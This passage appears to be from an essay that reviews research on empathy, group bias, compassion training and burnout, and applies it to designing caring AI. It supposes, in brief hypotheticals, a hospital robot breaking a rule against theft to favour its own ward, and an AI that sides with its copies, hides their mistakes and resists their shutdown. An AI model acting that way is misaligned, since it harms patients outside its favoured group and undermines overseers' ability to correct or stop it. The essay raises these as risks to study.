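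Engineers could also stop copying the human pattern and write a reward that adds up the estimated welfare of everyone, seen or unseen. The robot's concern would then scale with the number of people affected, whatever the value of *w*. It would rely less on shared feeling and more on cognitive empathy, because it would have to estimate the welfare of people it had never met. This reward would also be close to the total utilitarianism that Hendrycks warns about.

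## Experiments on empathy between groups

So far the hospital robot has distinguished only between patients it can see and patients on a list. People also distinguish between those who belong to their group (the in-group) and those who don't (the out-group). Psychologists have found that people often feel more empathy for their in-group, and call this group bias in empathy. Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting predicts this bias, and also that an enemy's pain can be pleasant.

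### Pain on both sides

In 2009, Xiaojing Xu and colleagues scanned the brains of 17 Chinese and 16 white students while they watched video clips of a needle pricking a Chinese or a white face, or a cotton swab touching it. When the face was of the viewer's own race, the needle raised activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, the regions associated with affective empathy for pain. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* reports that the upper part of the anterior cingulate showed no increase when the face was of the other race.

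Grit Hein and colleagues (2010) connected such responses to helping. They scanned 16 football fans while they watched a fan of their own team or of a rival team receive painful shocks. The participants could then spare the other man some of the pain by taking it themselves. As *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* describes, the left anterior insula responded more to the pain of a fellow fan, and participants with a stronger response were more willing to share that pain. A rival's pain produced more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. Participants who showed more of this activity, and who thought worse of the rival, were less likely to help him.

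This result closely matches Byrnes's theory, but 16 people are very few for a study of individual differences. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so any significant correlation will look strong. The true correlation behind a result of 0.5 could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.8.

Later researchers pooled many such studies. The largest meta-analysis, *A Meta‐Analysis of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* (Sng, Lim and colleagues, 2026), includes 30 studies in which some part of the brain responded more to the in-group during an empathy task, with a median sample of about 20 people. This response was most consistent in a region that processes bodily sensation, and less consistent in several others, including the left insula and the amygdala. Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2025) pooled 19 papers and found consistent effects in the left anterior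 insula and the medial prefrontal cortex. An earlier meta-analysis, *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition*, found consistent effects only in the upper medial prefrontal cortex. All three analyses found that group membership affects brain responses, but in different regions.

None of these analyses measures how large the bias is. They pool the locations of peak activity that studies report, which leaves out studies that found no difference between groups. Sng and colleagues used a lenient statistical threshold for their main results, though the core regions survived a stricter one. Fourteen of the empathy studies they collected reported regions that responded more to the out-group. Sng and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis by Saarinen and others that found no neural bias among members of minorities.

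In *Intergroup Empathy*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Belgrade, Čolić (2023) reviewed the field and found a bias in empathy between groups in every neural study but not in every behavioural one. Researchers have usually explained this mismatch by saying that people hide their prejudices. Čolić therefore ran four experiments on football fans, who have little reason to hide theirs. The first two repeated common laboratory tasks with many more participants than usual, and fans judged the pain of rivals and fellow fans similarly. The other two used more realistic scenes, and a bias appeared only when the painful event was related to football.

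In *Behavioral Investigation of the Influence of Social Categorization on Empathy for Pain*, Montalan, Lelard and colleagues (2012) had assigned people to arbitrary groups and found that the labels alone biased their judgements of the pain in pictures of hands and feet. Čolić's larger samples make it doubtful that labels always have this effect. The bias can even reverse. *Culture, Sex, and Group-Bias in Trait and State Empathy* describes a study in which Chinese participants empathised more with their own ethnic group's sadness but more with another group's happiness, while Australians favoured their own group in both.

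Together, the imaging studies make it likely that group membership affects the brain's response to other people's pain, at least in the majority groups that researchers usually study. They are poor evidence about how much group membership affects helping.

### The total and the gap

An agent's total empathy and the gap between its empathy for two groups can change in opposite directions. Suppose a woman has 10 units of empathy for her own group and 8 for outsiders.

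| | In-group | Out-group | Total | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 1.25 |
| All empathy doubled | 20 | 16 | 36 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Only out-group empathy raised | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling all her empathy doubles the gap between her empathy for her own group and her empathy for outsiders, though the ratio stays the same. Raising only her empathy for outsiders until the two are equal removes the gap but adds much less to the total. Her score on a questionnaire about how much she generally cares about others would therefore improve more from the doubling.

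*Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* (Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe, 2017) compared how empathy for one's own group and empathy for an out-group relate to attitudes in real conflicts. It studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. In all three samples, people with more empathy for the out-group were more willing to help it and less willing to accept passive harm to it, such as withholding help or preventing others from giving it. The opposite was true of people with more empathy for their own group. Both results held when the researchers controlled for general empathic concern.

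In the American experiment, Bruneau and colleagues told 84 people that they would play for a team of English speakers against a team of Arabic speakers. Participants read about good and bad events in the lives of eight people on each team, such as a serious illness, and rated how good and how bad each event made them feel. Their average empathy score was 80.7 for Americans and 78.3 for Arabs, a small gap. They could then solve up to 20 puzzles, each earning ten cents for an Arab charity. A week later, 68 of them said what share of American visas should go to Arabs, and divided a bonus between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen. People with a larger empathy gap were less generous to the out-group on all of these measures, although the correlations were modest.

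These studies did not manipulate empathy, so hostility towards Arabs could have reduced both people's empathy for them and their willingness to solve puzzles for them. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who feel more empathy will treat everyone better. Bruneau's team also cites interviews with people who had carried out or attempted extreme violence against another group. These people had a great deal of empathy for their own side.

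Doubling everyone's empathy would strengthen whatever tendency they already had to help outsiders or not, and that tendency depends on how strongly each kind of empathy affects behaviour. Suppose the woman's empathy is 8 for outsiders and 10 for her own group, and her willingness to help outsiders is the first number minus the second. Doubling both moves her willingness from −2 to −4. If in-group empathy counts only half as much, doubling moves it from 3 to 6.

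This could lead the hospital robot to do harm. Suppose it gives patients on its own ward a weight of 1 and patients on another ward a weight of 0.8. Taking a pain pump from the other ward would improve its own patient's welfare by 5 units and reduce another patient's by 6. The theft does more harm than good, but with an empathy weight of *w* it is worth 5*w* − 4.8*w*, or 0.2*w*, to the robot. If a rule against theft carries a penalty of 1, the robot takes the pump only when *w* exceeds 5. If the other ward's patients had a weight of 0.9, the theft would be worth −0.4*w*, and the robot would not take the pump at any positive *w*.

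A small bias may therefore go unnoticed while empathy is weak and become harmful when it is strong.

### Empathy that turns into hostility

Bloom's warning that empathy for victims can lead to cruelty has some experimental support. In 2014, Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin asked 69 people about a time when someone had threatened or hurt a person close to them. Those who had felt more empathy reported more aggression against the offender, but this link depended on how serious the threat was and on which variants they had of two genes. The genes are for receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin, hormones involved in social bonds.

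In a second study, 162 participants learned about a student who was competing with another for a prize, and decided how much painfully hot sauce the competitor would have to consume. The competitor had done nothing wrong. Inducing empathy for the first student increased the amount of sauce, but again only among participants with certain gene variants, and in one case only when that student was also distressed. Effects that depend on a single gene variant often fail to replicate, especially in samples this small. Empathy might cause aggression against a bystander, but this experiment is weak evidence that it usually does.

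Studies of political hostility have used much larger samples. Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020) surveyed 1,000 Americans about their feelings towards the two main parties. As the researchers expected, people with more empathic concern disliked the opposing party more. They also seemed more tolerant of its members. All else equal, a person at the top of the scale for empathic concern was about 27 percentage points more likely than a person at the bottom to give the other party the worst possible rating, and 32 points more likely to say that she would not mind at all if a relative married one of its members or a neighbour put up its campaign sign.

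The same team gave 1,232 students at the University of Houston a story about a campus protest. Protesters had stopped a speech by someone known for inflammatory remarks about one of the parties, and had struck a bystander who wanted to listen. Students low in empathic concern were about equally willing to stop the speech whichever party the speaker had attacked. Among students with fairly high concern, support for stopping it was 3.22 on a seven-point scale when the speaker was on their side and 3.77 when the speaker was not. These students were also more likely to find the bystander's injury at least slightly funny if he had come to hear an opponent (68 per cent) than if he had come to hear someone on their side (54 per cent). But more concerned students felt more sympathy for the bystander and less desire to punish the protesters, regardless of party.

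Dutch researchers later repeated both studies in *Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization*. Their survey of 1,258 voters again linked empathic concern to warmer feelings about one's own party and colder feelings about the party one likes least. The results of their experiment, with 438 students, matched the original less closely. Students with high concern were more willing to silence an opponent than an ally, but this bias did not grow with concern as it had in Houston. The sample was too small to test whether concern made people enjoy an opponent's injury.

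The Dutch study also found that perspective-taking, a form of cognitive empathy, was associated with less hostility between camps. The students who were best at it showed no bias about whom to silence. The American team had found little evidence of this, and pointed to earlier experiments in which taking a rival's perspective made people more selfish in competitive games. Cognitive empathy may reduce hostility where parties are used to compromise, as they are in the Netherlands, but two countries are too few to tell.

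Other surveys suggest that empathic people are kinder to outsiders. *Empathy During Crises* reports on more than a thousand Germans in the first months of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine. Those with more empathy, especially empathic concern, supported policies that help refugees more strongly. They also saw a smaller gap between how close they were to their own groups and to others. *The negative impact of xenophobia on compassion with suffering out-group members* reports that xenophobia reduces compassion for outsiders less in people who are generally empathic.

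Competition may explain the difference. An opposing party is a rival, and many voters think it harms people they care about, whereas refugees from a war are victims. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* found that people had less empathy for political opponents than for allies, and attributed differences between liberals and conservatives to how moral they judged their opponents to be. If competition is the explanation, a more empathic AI could treat outsiders well in ordinary circumstances but badly once it saw them as a threat to its own side. But none of the political studies changed anyone's empathy, so they can't show that amplifying it would have this effect.

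### Oxytocin

The hormone oxytocin contributes to birth, nursing and the bond between mother and child, and in 2005 researchers reported that a nasal spray of it made men more trusting with money. These findings made oxytocin look like a direct way to increase human kindness. Carsten De Dreu, a Dutch psychologist, and his colleagues then argued that its effects do not extend beyond a person's own group.

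In experiments De Dreu's team published in 2010, men inhaled oxytocin or a placebo and then made decisions about money as members of small groups. Oxytocin made them more generous to their own group. It also made them less cooperative with rival groups that could harm their own, but it did not make them want to hurt rivals for its own sake. The team called this pattern "tend and defend". In 2011 they reported that oxytocin made Dutch men favour people with Dutch names over people with Arab or German names, including in imagined dilemmas about whom to sacrifice to save others.

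The evidence from oxytocin experiments is too weak to show that a caring drive turns into partiality as it gets stronger, or to serve as a warning about Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts. Frances Chen, Robert Kumsta and Markus Heinrichs objected in 2011 that the experiments showed favouritism towards insiders much more clearly than hostility to outsiders, and that being kinder to one group does not require being crueller to another. In 2013, Simone Shamay-Tsoory and others reported an opposite result, in which oxytocin made Jewish Israelis more empathic towards Palestinians in pain.

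Researchers then questioned the whole method. In 2016, Hasse Walum, Irwin Waldman and Larry Young calculated that a typical study of oxytocin spray had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of realistic size. With samples that small, a large share of the positive results will be flukes, and the real effects among them will look bigger than they are. The same year, Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig pointed out that very little of the hormone gets from the nose to the brain. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and others tested the original claim about trust with 677 participants and found no overall effect.

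That replication tested trust, not favouritism, so it doesn't directly refute De Dreu. But his experiments used the same spray, in samples of about 50 to 80 men. It would be unwise to use them to decide whether a stronger caring drive makes people more partial.

### Rats that free their companions

Experiments on rats allow much better control over which individuals are familiar to each other. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason at the University of Chicago put one rat in a narrow tube inside an arena and let its cagemate roam around it. The tube's door opened only from the outside. Over about two weeks of daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open it and release the trapped rat. When a second tube contained chocolate chips, the free rats opened both tubes and often left some chocolate for their cagemates.

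Other researchers suspect that the rats wanted company more than they wanted to relieve distress. The Chicago team had tried to rule this out by having the door release the trapped rat into a separate space. Rats that already knew how to open the door kept opening it, but critics replied that this might have been habit.

Whatever their motive, rats help selectively. In a 2014 study, white rats freed strangers of their own strain but generally did not free strangers of a black-hooded strain. After two weeks of sharing a cage with one black-hooded rat, they freed black-hooded strangers too. White rats raised from birth in a black-hooded litter helped black-hooded strangers as adults, but not strangers of their own strain. Rats apparently learn which strain to help from the rats they live with, and have no inborn preference for animals that look like themselves.

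In 2021, Ben-Ami Bartal and others measured the rats' brain activity during the test. Parts of the frontal cortex and the insula were active whichever strain the trapped rat belonged to. The nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward and motivation, was active mainly when the trapped rat belonged to the in-group, and its activity correlated with helping. The rats may therefore have registered an outsider's distress without being motivated to help. If so, strengthening the response to distress would not make them help outsiders, and researchers would have to change what the response is connected to. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the study did not manipulate brain activity.

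### Contact, shared teams and learning

People's biases also change with experience. In 2015, Yuan Cao and colleagues studied 30 Chinese participants and found that those who had more contact with people of another race showed less racial bias in their brain responses to pain. This correlation could arise because less biased people seek more contact, but a 2016 experiment by Hein and colleagues avoids this problem. Participants expected painful shocks, and another person could give up money to spare them. For some participants, this person belonged to their own national group, and for others, to an out-group for which they initially had less empathy.

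Help from the outsider surprised participants, and the anterior insula produced a learning signal that reflected this surprise. The stronger the signal, the more a participant's brain later responded to the pain of a different member of the out-group. A few such experiences were enough to increase this response. The result needs repeating because each condition had only about 20 participants, but it is one of the few in which an intervention raised empathy for the out-group in particular.

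A meta-analysis of 238 samples (152,985 people) found that good experiences with an out-group were associated with less prejudice and bad experiences with more, and that bad experiences had the larger effect. An AI that kept learning from its encounters could therefore become either more or less biased.

Giving people a team in common can help too. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes experiments from 2012 by Feng Sheng and Shihui Han, in which participants' brains at first responded more strongly to pain on faces of their own race. Their response to the pain of people of the other race increased when those people were put on their team, or when participants were asked to pay attention to what the person felt. But racial bias remained in two brain-scan studies. Shen, Hu and colleagues, in *Racial bias in neural response for pain is modulated by minimal group*,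 found that arbitrary groups altered the racial bias of Chinese participants, but the anterior cingulate still responded more to Chinese faces. Contreras-Huerta, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain*, found a racial bias among 20 people assigned to mixed-race groups.

In three experiments with invented groups, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015) found in *Minding the Gap* that short descriptions of people on both sides narrowed the gap in empathy between groups, and that descriptions of their thoughts and feelings narrowed it most. The descriptions seem to have kept participants from registering who belonged to which group. This is encouraging for AI, because a machine could read a description of everyone its decision affects.

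A broader shared identity often leads people to help more outsiders, but it still leaves some out. Mark Levine and colleagues showed this in 2005 with supporters of Manchester United. In the first experiment, each supporter wrote about being a fan of the club, then walked across a university campus and saw a runner fall and hurt his ankle. Twelve of 13 supporters helped when the runner wore a Manchester United shirt, compared with three of ten when he wore the shirt of Liverpool, a rival club, and four of 12 when he wore a plain shirt. In a second experiment, supporters instead wrote about what they had in common with all football fans. This time, eight of ten helped the runner in a United shirt and seven of ten helped him in a Liverpool shirt, but only two of nine helped him in a plain shirt.

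The samples were very small, but the supporters needed only a different idea of who was one of them, not more empathy, to help a Liverpool fan. People who give kidneys to strangers show that concern can extend a long way even without this change, since they feel no closer to strangers than other people do.

### Who would be an AI's in-group

Nobody knows whom a brain-like AGI would treat as members of its own group. The fostered rats suggest that this could depend more on whom it spends time with than on what it is made of. Language models playing a character with a given nationality or religion already attribute stronger emotions to members of that character's group.

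The AI's in-group would most likely be its users, since it would spend most of its time with them and get much of its reward from pleasing them. Customers might want an AI that is loyal to them, but decisions made for a user often affect other people. A hospital robot that saw the doctors as its in-group might side with them against a patient who complained. If two companies in a dispute each had a devoted AI, making both AIs more empathetic could make the dispute worse.

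An AI might instead become attached to its makers, who test and correct it. That could make it easier to oversee, because it would care what they thought of it. But it would also give a few people a powerful ally against everyone else, and the stronger its attachment to them, the less concern for outsiders could restrain it.

Humanity is a much better in-group, because it leaves no person outside. Byrnes in effect chooses it by preferring to tune an AGI's innate detectors to people. Animals and any AIs that could suffer would then be outsiders. The supporters Levine studied belonged to two groups at once, fans of one club and fans of football, and what they had just written about determined which one counted. Similarly, an AI could care about all of humanity in most situations and still side with its users when their interests clashed with a stranger's.

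An AI's in-group would be most dangerous to people if it consisted of other AIs. Copies of a model resemble it far more than any person does, and a large team of them might work together all day with little human contact. If Millidge is right that similar representations of self and other produce empathy, an AI would empathise most with its copies. It might then hide their mistakes or resist a decision to shut them down.

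In Byrnes's theory, the outcome depends on the detectors, which would be hard to design for an AI that deals with people mainly in writing. A detector for human faces and voices would not respond to a user who types, while one for humanlike writing would respond to other AIs that write like people as well as to the user. AE Studio's training raises a similar problem, because somebody has to choose which others the model should learn to represent as it represents itself.

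Designers could test an AI for bias by presenting it with the same suffering in a user, a stranger, the user's rival and another AI, and comparing its responses at several strengths of empathy. The tests would have to include real conflicts of interest among the four, because the football fans in Čolić's study seemed to have no bias until the pain was related to football.

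## Distress, compassion training and burnout

In most experiments on empathy, participants see someone suffer for a few minutes, but nurses see suffering on every shift. If sharing patients' pain wears a nurse down, the empathy that first made her attentive could lead her to leave bedside care within a few years. This exhaustion is usually called compassion fatigue, a term that *Breaking the taboo*, a study of eight Swedish psychologists, traces to a 1992 article by Carla Joinson, who thought nurses were especially prone to it.

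Tania Singer, a neuroscientist at the Max Planck Society in Germany, and Olga Klimecki, a psychologist who worked with her, think "compassion fatigue" is the wrong name. In their view, sharing others' pain exhausts carers, and compassion protects them. If they are right, designers could give an AI a great deal of compassion without making it share people's pain.

### Two responses to suffering

On their account, affective empathy does not harm a carer as long as she remembers that the pain is someone else's. It turns into personal distress when it becomes so intense that she loses track of whose pain it is. Compassion is a separate response that she can feel without taking on the pain. Singer (2025) calls the term "compassion fatigue" a misnomer in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* and suggests "empathic distress fatigue" instead.

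The idea came partly from scans of Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk and former molecular biologist. During the scans, he thought about starving, neglected children he had seen in a documentary about an orphanage. When he practised compassion, activity rose in brain regions associated with reward, and he reported warmth, concern and a strong wish to help. The researchers then asked him only to share the children's pain. Regions associated with empathy for pain became active, and he reported great distress, which lifted only when he returned to compassion. But Ricard had spent decades in a tradition that prizes compassion, so his reports are weak evidence of how other people would respond. Singer's group then trained beginners.

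### Empathy first, compassion second

In *The Compassionate Brain*, Klimecki and Singer (2017) describe two experiments that used the same test. Participants lay in a scanner and watched short clips. Half the clips showed people suffering, such as a woman crying after an earthquake, and half showed everyday life. After each clip, participants rated their empathy, positive feelings and negative feelings.

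In the first experiment, one group took a compassion course for about a week. They pictured a benefactor, themselves, a friend, a neutral person, a difficult person and finally all beings, and wished each of them happiness. A control group spent the same time learning to memorise lists by placing the items along an imagined route through Zurich. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* (Zeng, Chio and colleagues, 2017) lists 31 women in the compassion group and 33 in the control group. After the course, the compassion group reported more positive feelings than before, even while watching people suffer, but their negative feelings did not change.

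In the second experiment, 25 women trained the two responses one after the other. For about a week, they practised feeling other people's suffering as if it were their own, using phrases such as "I share your pain". They then practised compassion for another week. A control group of 28 women did memory training for both weeks. The researchers scanned everyone at the start and after each week.

Empathy training increased the women's negative feelings, along with activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex. They also found the everyday clips more unpleasant, even though the people in them were not suffering. After the week of compassion training, their negative feelings returned to the starting level and their positive feelings rose. According to the original report, *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2013),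 compassion training increased activity in a separate set of regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex.

The first week was one of the few attempts to amplify affective empathy in people, and it resulted in distress, as Singer and Klimecki had predicted. The recovery in the second week is harder to interpret. Everyone learned empathy first, so the women may have felt better partly because they had stopped practising something unpleasant. A third group that rested in the second week could have settled this. The researchers did not assign the women to groups at random. After a week of learning to feel pain or warmth, the women may also have reported what they thought the researchers wanted. Ricard co-authored the study. The study also did not measure whether anyone helped.

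In the first experiment, compassion training on its own left negative feelings unchanged, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to have compassion without distress. Klimecki and Singer take this as a sign that compassionate people do not turn away from suffering. They also cite a study of experienced meditators, in which reinterpreting an upsetting scene reduced negative feelings most and compassion raised positive feelings most. Compassion training seems to add warm feelings without removing the discomfort.

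The brain networks for compassion and for sharing pain also overlap. *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering* cites a meta-analysis of 16 imaging studies that linked compassion to several regions, including the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate, the core regions for sharing pain. Lutz, Brefczynski-Lewis and colleagues (2008), in *Regulation of the Neural Circuitry of Emotion by Compassion Meditation*, played sounds of distress to people who were practising compassion. The insula responded more strongly in expert meditators than in beginners, so the more practised group was, if anything, more responsive to distress.

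### Whether trained compassion leads to help

Susanne Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer used a computer game to measure helping. Two players hunt for treasure worth real money, gates block their paths, and either player can use a scarce key to open a gate for the other. After a day of compassion training and some practice at home, 27 women helped more often than before, while 32 women given memory training instead did not. The women who had practised compassion most helped most when the other player could not return the favour. But neither group became more generous in a simpler task that only asked them to share money with someone.

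Weng, Fox and colleagues (2013) used a stricter comparison in *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering*. They randomly assigned people to practise either compassion or reappraisal, a way of reinterpreting stressful events to feel less upset, for half an hour a day over two weeks. Participants then watched a player with $10 give only $1 to a player who had nothing. They could spend some of their own $5 to make the first player hand over twice what they spent. Spending $2 would have left the two players with equal amounts. People trained in compassion spent $1.14 on average, and people trained in reappraisal spent $0.62.

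In the compassion group, those who became less agitated by pictures of suffering tended to spend more, which fits Singer and Klimecki's theory well. However, Weng's team did not measure generosity before the training, and it analysed only 41 of the 56 people who finished, because the other 15 suspected the players were not real. Some participants may also have wanted to punish the unfair player, since the money came from him.

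The largest test is the ReSource project, Singer's nine-month study of 332 people. It taught attention, compassion and perspective-taking (cognitive empathy) in separate three-month courses. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) combined measures such as donations to charity, help in the treasure game and sharing with strangers into one score for altruistic behaviour. Only the compassion course raised this score, though one of the three groups that took the course showed no significant rise over the study.

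Participants described themselves as kinder after each of the three courses, but these descriptions were unrelated to changes in their behavior. This is a good reason to distrust studies of compassion that rely on questionnaires.

Expectations may account for part of the effect. *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2021) compared three groups over four weeks, all of which listened to a short account of someone's suffering each day. One group of 21 people also took a course in compassion meditation on a mobile device, and another of 18 used a salt-water nasal spray that they believed contained oxytocin. The third group, also of 18, only listened to the accounts. Before and after the four weeks, everyone could donate some of their earnings to charities that helped people like those in the accounts.

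The meditators' donations did not change significantly. Donations fell in the group that only listened, so the meditators ended up giving about $8 more than that group. They also gave about $6 more than the people with the fake spray, but this difference was not statistically significant in groups this small. Compassion training may therefore have prevented a decline more than it increased generosity. The decline suggests that hearing about other people's misery for a couple of minutes a day can make someone less generous within a month. But the people with the fake spray heard the same kind of stories, and their donations did not fall significantly, so exposure alone may not be enough.

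Reviews of the wider literature disagree about how much to trust it. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) reviewed 22 randomised trials and rated none of them as strong in quality. Meditation seemed to increase compassion and empathy but had no clear effect on aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection. Compassion rose significantly only in studies whose control group did nothing, and only when one of the study's authors taught the meditation. The type of control group may matter less than this suggests, because the estimated effect was almost the same in studies that gave the control group something to do (a correlation of 0.37, against 0.36). There were too few of these studies to rule out an effect of zero.

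Christina Luberto and colleagues were more positive in a meta-analysis of 26 trials, also from 2018. They found small to medium effects on self-reports and observed behaviour, though more than half of the trials compared meditation with no activity.

For amplification, it matters whether more training produces more compassion. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 22 reports on compassion meditation and similar practices, and found few significant links between how much people practised and how much they changed. In the experiment that trained empathy and then compassion, the amount of practice did not predict any of the outcomes. Participants chose how much to practise, and those who found it hard may have practised more, which could hide a real effect. Still, the evidence gives no reason to assume that doubling the training would double the compassion.

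These courses changed whom people felt compassion for as well as how strongly they felt it. Participants practised compassion towards strangers, people they found difficult and all beings. An engineer who only increased a reward weight would not broaden compassion in this way.

### Burnout among health workers

Psychologists usually describe burnout as a combination of emotional exhaustion, a low sense of accomplishment and depersonalisation, which means treating patients as objects. Surveys usually find that more empathic staff are less burnt out, the opposite of what we would expect if empathy in general caused burnout. Helen Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed ten studies of health workers in 2017, and in eight of them people with more empathy had less burnout.

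But a total score can hide opposite effects. Results differ between the most common questionnaire's scales for perspective-taking, empathic concern and personal distress.

- *Perspective-taking* goes with less burnout. Martin Lamothe and colleagues found this among 294 French general practitioners in 2014.
- *Empathic concern* also went with less burnout among these doctors, who seemed best protected when they scored high on both scales. In a 2013 survey of 7,584 physicians by Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and Jean Decety, concern and perspective-taking were both associated with satisfaction from caring for others.
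- *Personal distress* goes with more burnout. In the same survey of physicians, it was associated with burnout and with symptoms of trauma from other people's suffering. *Self-Oriented Empathy and Compassion Fatigue* makes a similar distinction among counsellors, linking fatigue to empathy that centres on the counsellor's own reactions.

Singer and Klimecki would expect this pattern. However, the questionnaire has no scale for affective empathy itself, so it can't be used to test whether sharing a patient's pain is harmful when the carer can bear it. Its personal distress scale includes items on losing control in emergencies. People who agree with these items may cope badly with any kind of stress, which would make them likely to burn out even in a job without patients.

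A survey taken at one moment also cannot show what causes what. In 2012, Franck Zenasni and colleagues described three possibilities for doctors: burnout erodes empathy, empathy uses up the doctor's resources and causes burnout, or empathy protects against burnout. A survey might find a nurse who is exhausted and feels little for her patients. She may have stopped caring because she was exhausted, or become exhausted because work she did not care about had no meaning for her. Or her ward may be short of staff, leaving her both tired and hurried. Surveys also miss people who have already resigned. If the nurses who shared the most pain left first, a survey of those who remained would make empathy look safer than it is.

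Studies that follow people over time help somewhat. In a study published in 2002, Lisa Bellini, Michael Baime and Judy Shea followed 61 new doctors in the United States through their first year of hospital work. The doctors began with more empathic concern and less personal distress than most people. Five months later, they were more depressed, angry and tired, their distress had risen and their concern had fallen. Concern can evidently fall under pressure, but the study had no comparison group, and so many things changed at once that it can't show whether the distress caused the fall.

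Colin West and colleagues (2006) surveyed 184 doctors in training every three months. Doctors who believed they had made a serious mistake became more burnt out afterwards, and doctors who were more burnt out or less empathic were more likely to report a mistake in the next three months. Burnout, lower empathy and bad care may therefore reinforce one another.

Researchers still disagree about whether compassion fatigue reduces carers' ability to empathise or their willingness to make the effort. *Kindergarten teachers’ compassion fatigue*, from February 2026, describes both views. The second draws on experiments in which people who are not burnt out also avoid empathy.

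### Choosing not to empathise

Daryl Cameron, who had earlier argued that people dampen their feelings for large groups, published 11 experiments with colleagues in 2019 on whether people choose to empathise. More than 1,200 participants saw photographs of strangers, such as child refugees, and before each one they chose between two decks of cards. For one deck, they were asked to feel what the person was feeling and describe it. For the other, they were asked only to describe outward features, such as the person's age. On average, they chose the empathy deck 35 per cent of the time.

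Nobody asked the participants for money or help, so they were not avoiding empathy to save money. They also avoided sharing other people's happiness, which suggests they were not only protecting themselves from pain. They rated empathy as more demanding than description, and those who found it most demanding avoided it most. When the researchers told some participants that they were unusually good at empathy, those participants chose it more often. Cameron's team concluded that people avoid empathy largely because it takes mental effort.

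The choice was artificial. Guessing a stranger's feelings from a photograph is harder than noting their age, so people may have been avoiding a difficult writing task. Empathising with a photograph also helps nobody. In 2021, Gregory Depow and colleagues asked 246 American adults about empathy during their daily lives. People mostly empathised with those close to them, and with happy feelings about three times as often as with unhappy ones. Empathy in daily life generally went with greater wellbeing.

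Depow's team also found that sharing feelings, taking someone's perspective and feeling compassion usually occurred together, so people rarely have one of Singer and Klimecki's two responses without the other in ordinary life.

Compassion evidently does not feel easier than empathy to people without training, contrary to what Singer's theory might suggest. In 2022, Julian Scheffer, Cameron and Michael Inzlicht repeated the card experiments with compassion in place of empathy. Participants avoided compassion too, though less for people close to them, and rated it as more taxing than either empathy or detachment. They had no training, and Singer could reply that practice would make compassion easier.

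### What carries over to a machine

Much human tiredness comes from the body. A nurse needs sleep, and years of stress affect her health. Software has no stress hormones, and engineers can start it in the same state for its thousandth patient as for its first. On this point, the burnout surveys are weak evidence about AI.

Effort has a closer counterpart in machines. Working out what a patient feels takes computation, so if designers reward a machine for being fast or using little compute, it will have a reason to do less of this work. The machine would not be tired, but like Cameron's participants it would choose the easier task when it could. Designers could reduce this problem by not penalizing the machine for time spent understanding people.

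Byrnes describes an incentive in people to get rid of unpleasant signals. This incentive is harder to remove from an AI than fatigue, because it arises in any system that loses reward when it perceives suffering and learns from the loss, whether or not the system feels anything. Depersonalisation is therefore the part of burnout most likely to carry over to AI. A machine that never tires could still learn to classify patients as objects, because perceiving an object would not reduce its reward.

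A brain-like AGI that kept learning after training would face the incentive to ignore suffering each time it saw a patient. A system that stopped learning after training would face it only during training, but would keep any habits of inattention it had learned. A system that represented suffering with no reward or punishment attached would not have this incentive, but it would have no motive to help either.

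A weaker response to other people's pain is sometimes useful, since a doctor who winced at every needle would work badly. In 2007, Yawei Cheng and colleagues showed videos of needles entering someone's skin to 14 doctors who practised acupuncture and 14 other people. Brain regions associated with pain responded in the other people but not in the doctors. The doctors also rated the needles as less painful than the others did. They may have been right, since they knew acupuncture, or they may have lost some sensitivity to what their patients felt.

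### Compassion without distress

Some researchers conclude that designers should amplify compassion and leave out shared distress. An experiment reported in USC Dornsife's *How the Brain Learns to Care* (2025) suggests that pleasant signals alone can create some concern. Participants watched a cartoon character's good and bad moments. Those who gained points whenever the character was happy later felt more empathy for it, even after the points stopped. They were also more inclined to choose gifts the character would like when this meant giving something up themselves. Yi Zhang, who led the study, thinks the findings could help in designing AI. But Zhang's team suspects that such bonds form less easily in competition, where one person's gain is another's loss. Byrnes would also expect the concern to fade eventually without further reward.

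The main objection is that compassion may depend on distress to detect suffering. Singer accepts that untrained people usually share someone's pain before they feel compassion, though she says that experts like Ricard can skip the first step. The National Academies workshop summary also describes empathy as coming before compassion. *A systematic review of family carers' experience of compassion*, from April 2026, goes further and counts the capacity to resonate with suffering, while tolerating the difficult feelings, as part of compassion. If people usually notice suffering by sharing it, an agent that doesn't share pain might overlook many of those who need its compassion, even if it has goodwill.

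People born unable to feel pain provide a partial test. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 of them in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The participants judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did. But when they watched videos of injuries in which nobody grimaced or cried out, they gave lower estimates of the pain than other people did. Those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire gave more accurate estimates. So people who have never felt pain can recognize it in others, but they are more likely to underestimate it when the injured person does not show it.

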